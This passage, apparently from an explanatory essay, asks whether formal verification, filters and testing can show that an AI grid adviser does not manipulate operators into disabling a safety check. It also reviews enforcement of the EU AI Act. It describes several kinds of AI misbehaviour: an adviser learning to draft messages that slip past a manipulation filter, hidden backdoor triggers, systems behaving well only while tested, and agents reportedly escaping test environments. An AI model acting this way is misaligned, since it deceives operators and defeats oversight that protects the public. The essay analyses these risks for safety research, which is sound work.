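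The adviser's beliefs are no easier to establish. Zac Hatfield-Dodds points out in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model has a few billion numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify verification, but the conclusions would then apply to a different system. Dalrymple and colleagues add that somebody could hide a backdoor in a model, a trigger that sets off bad behaviour, so that finding it without knowing the trigger is as hard as breaking a code.

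Guaranteed-safe designs normally avoid this problem because they check the system's output and don't need to know what goes on inside it, which is an advantage when the output is a schedule. But if the definition of manipulation includes the adviser's intent, the verifier has to look inside the system.

### Comparing two runs of one night

An inspector with a complete record of the night could tell whether any line had overloaded, but not whether the adviser had manipulated the operator, because manipulation depends partly on what the operator would have done without the report.

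Computer scientists call a condition on a single run of a system a property, and a condition that compares several runs a *hyperproperty*. Secrecy is a hyperproperty. A program keeps a password secret if any two runs that differ only in the password print the same thing, so nobody can confirm secrecy from one printout. Dalrymple and colleagues include hyperproperties among the things that a safety specification can express but a reward function typically can't. ARIA's injury specification is a hyperproperty because it compares a run under the AI controller with a run under DoNothing.

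In a model, a verifier can easily start two copies in the same state, give the report to only one, and prove something about how they then differ. This works well for power lines, but for a human operator the proof depends entirely on the model of the operator. Nobody can check the result by repeating the comparison on a real person, because someone who has read the report can't return to the state they were in before reading it.

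An experiment with many operators can measure the report's average influence, but it can't show whether the report changed a particular operator's decision. Suppose 12 of 100 operators who read the report switch off the check, while only 2 of another 100 do so without reading it. If the groups are alike, the report changed the decision of at least 10 of the 12, but the experiment doesn't show which ones.

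Influence isn't manipulation either. A good warning about transformer seven also makes operators do things they wouldn't otherwise have done. To separate the two, the company would have to vary the facts as well as the report, and compare four versions of the night:

| | Adviser sends its report | Adviser sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The check works | Does the operator switch it off? | Does the operator switch it off? |
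| The check is faulty | Does the operator switch it off? | Does the operator switch it off? |

If the adviser's report gets the check switched off equally often whether or not the check is faulty, the adviser's influence does not depend on the truth. This comparison would miss manipulation through a true but frightening story about a patient, told only when the check works badly. Someone must also choose what counts as "nothing" when measuring influence, a baseline problem that also arose in the work on changing preferences.

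Ammann also recommends a monitor in case the world model is wrong. It compares what happens with what the model predicted, and hands over to a backup if they differ. The monitor can catch an overheating line because the evidence appears in a single run. It could also detect an operator behaving in a way that the model had ruled out. But if the model allows for operators who sometimes switch off the check, the monitor can't distinguish an operator who does so because of the adviser from one who had good reasons.

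### Messages chosen to pass the check

Since manipulation is hard to define, the company might measure something close to it, such as the score that a trained filter gives each message. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute measure can agree with people's judgments in normal situations and still fail when an AI system optimises against it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

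Suppose the filter catches 99% of manipulative messages. If the adviser writes one such message, it has a 1% chance of getting through. If it drafts k of them and the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

With 12 drafts this is 11%, with 100 it is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. One chatbot in the persuasion trials already chose from at least a dozen drafts at each turn. If the adviser's training rewards cheap schedules and the filter blocks some of them, the adviser may learn, without being told to, to write whatever gets past the filter and still works.

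The same selection undermines the bound for the statistical model. A model that is wrong about one report in a thousand on average may be wrong about a much larger share of the reports that an optimiser picks. The adviser gains most when the model mistakenly rates as harmless a report that gets the check switched off.

Capping the specification's score at full compliance helps only if the system optimises nothing else, but the adviser also has to produce cheap schedules. If it may send any message with a manipulation score below 0.1, and more persuasive messages save more money, it will tend to send messages that score just under 0.1.

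In response to worries about imperfect specifications, Ammann says that narrow AI systems can search a specification for gaps by producing surprising cases that it allows. Such a search might well have found the list of true incidents that omits the replaced sensor. People can also read and dispute a written specification, which they can't do with values a neural network has absorbed in training.

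There may be limits to what can be verified. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous external concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. "Manipulation" seems at least as ambiguous. Young also proves that even simplified forms of what he calls semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, though proofs may still be possible in particular cases. He proposes relying on physically enforced limits that don't depend on the software, but these are the limits that a system can most easily get around through speech.

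### Three million clean trials

If the company can't prove that the reports are safe, it could test them. Suppose a report leads to some clear failure, such as an operator switching off a working check, with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, testers need this chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

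n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with a true rate of exactly one in a million would still have a 37% chance of a clean record, and at 95% confidence the record only rules out rates above about three in a million. Ruling out rates above one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million miles with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one.

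Three million trials with real operators would be very hard to arrange. If a country had 500 operators, each would have to read 6,000 reports. At seven minutes a report, that is 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. The operators would also know throughout that it was a test. The company could use simulated operators instead, but the result would be only as good as the model of how people react to text.

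Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining safeguards. If two filters each missed one manipulative message in 1,000 and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only one in a million, and testers would need only a few thousand examples to check each filter. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, in which several different AI models check for malicious inputs. But two language models trained on similar text probably make similar mistakes. If the second filter missed one in ten of the messages that got past the first, the pair would miss one in 10,000. An adviser that searched for messages that get past both filters would raise that rate further.

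Conditions also change after the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that once people are used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them. In the control room, an operator may trust the adviser far more after a year than during the trials. Some AI systems might also detect a test and behave well until it ends.

The history of bridges gives some reason to hope that theory can replace testing. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But that theory dealt with forces and materials, and persuasion is less well understood. Researchers still disagree about whether a conversation is more persuasive than a written message.

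### What guaranteed-safe AI leaves out

Hatfield-Dodds and another critic, Andrew Dickson, have argued against relying on formal verification for AI safety in general. Dickson, whom Ammann quotes at length, objects that proofs concern only simplified models of the world. Engineers who verified the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars proved that the program would run as designed, but not that the lander would land, or even that a transistor wouldn't fail. Similarly, a proof about the grid adviser's report might show that every number matches a sensor reading but nothing about the operator's decision. Dickson also thinks people shouldn't expect chatbots that are proven never to misinform anyone.

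Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much for it. A world model shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly what might go wrong and why. For the control room, that might mean requiring two people to agree before anyone switches off the check. This makes the operator test harder for the adviser whatever it writes, though the adviser can also persuade two people.

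Besides cautious models, Ammann's defence relies on short time horizons, help from AI, and a narrower scope.

The company could verify the system for a limited period, and shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes again. This works quite well for power lines but less well for operators, because they remember earlier reports. If each nightly report raises the operator's chance of switching off the check by 0.1 percentage points, and the limit is 0.2 points a night, every report passes, but after 200 nights the chance has risen by 20 points. The model could carry the operator's beliefs over from one night to the next and limit the total increase, but the guarantee would then no longer cover only a short period.

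Ammann expects AI assistants to make writing formal models much faster by suggesting parts, editing them and looking for contradictions, while human experts keep the models readable. She doesn't want to automate the work completely, because a misaligned assistant could deliberately introduce errors. Dickson objects that AI will mostly help with finding proofs, whereas the hard part is modelling and specification, and that AI good enough for the hard part may arrive too late. General models have since improved faster than ARIA expected, which favours Ammann on the timing. For speech, though, an assistant that understood operators well enough to certify a report could probably also write a very manipulative one.

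On scope, Ammann concedes a lot. She leaves out chatbots because natural language is so open that specifying safety formally seems intractable. Yet one of the dangers she wants it to address is AI that may no longer be safe to talk to directly because it can model and exploit human psychology. (At the upper end, she excludes systems able to discover and exploit new physics by computation alone.)

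These two positions are consistent. Her plan is to contain such a system and release only outputs that a verifier can check, such as a schedule, ideally with a proof that no other schedule is valid. She doesn't claim that anyone could verify what a manipulative system writes, and in her design people mostly wouldn't read it.

So the critics and Ammann disagree less about the operator's report than about the value of everything else. Ammann's case would be fairly strong if the grid adviser produced only schedules, since engineers understand grids and can hand control to a backup. But her case doesn't cover an adviser that is also allowed to write to people. That is awkward for a programme whose possible applications include certified decision-support, where the output is advice.

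### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union has banned some AI manipulation without requiring anyone to prove in advance that a message is safe. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act applies when four conditions hold together, as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
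2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission explains that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people give higher ratings to outputs that use them. The ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

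The third condition also compares what a person did with what they would have done otherwise, but the standard of proof is different. An authority needs only a plausible causal link, and it normally considers how an average member of the affected group would respond. The Commission borrowed this test from consumer law, where officials use their judgment and don't have to show that a certain percentage of people were misled. Verification requires a complete proof, so a plausible link isn't enough.

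The countdown at four in the morning would probably fall under the ban if somebody was injured. The Commission says that manipulative techniques often exploit situational factors, which seem to include tiredness, and its examples of subliminal techniques include altering people's sense of time so that they become impatient. Harm to the person on the stairs counts as well as harm to the operator. The list of real disconnections could also fall under the ban, because the Commission cites a European court ruling that even accurate information can mislead through its presentation.

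The notes on the electricity bills would probably fall outside the EU AI Act's ban. The Commission considers the scale of harm, but it also expects the effect on each individual to be material and significant, and no single customer loses much. The ban also focuses on changes in behaviour. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised a draft for this in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, arguing that a system could distort someone's preferences now and change their behaviour much later without breaking the rule. The final text has the same focus, although the Commission's guidelines mention effects on how people form opinions and beliefs.

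The quarterly reports to the regulator look like what the Commission calls lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people relevant and accurate information. A report that dwells on costs may strike an official as one-sided, as most company submissions are.

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That gives developers a reason to look for manipulation before they sell a system. Because likely harm is enough to break the ban, an authority could also act before anyone gets hurt. In practice it would need evidence, which usually comes from complaints or incidents, and a fine can't reverse harm such as a blackout. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

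### Enforcement up to December 2026

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it began to apply only on 2 August 2026. Member States had until August 2025 to name their enforcement authorities, but by March 2026 the official list had contact points for only eight of the 27 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

In May 2026 the European Commission reviewed the EU AI Act's list of banned practices. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) records that most Member States in the discussion saw no need to change the list, partly because they had so little practical experience of it. The Commission decided to keep monitoring AI companions, mental-support chatbots and addictive design, but it thinks the ban already covers the most harmful cases.

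No publicly known case seems to have tested the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation yet. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that they concerned the safety and security of general-purpose models, and copyright and training data. According to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that officials were preparing the first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, because AI agents had escaped from test environments. Those cases would also rest on the rules for general-purpose models.

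Since 2 December 2026, the list of banned practices has also included systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). A breach of this ban is much easier to recognise, because the image itself is most of the evidence.

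Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models also have a separate duty to address several large-scale risks, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among them. A company that built the grid adviser on such a model could ask the provider what it had done about that risk. The provider would describe tests and precautions for the model as a whole, and the operator would still have to decide whether to trust tonight's report.
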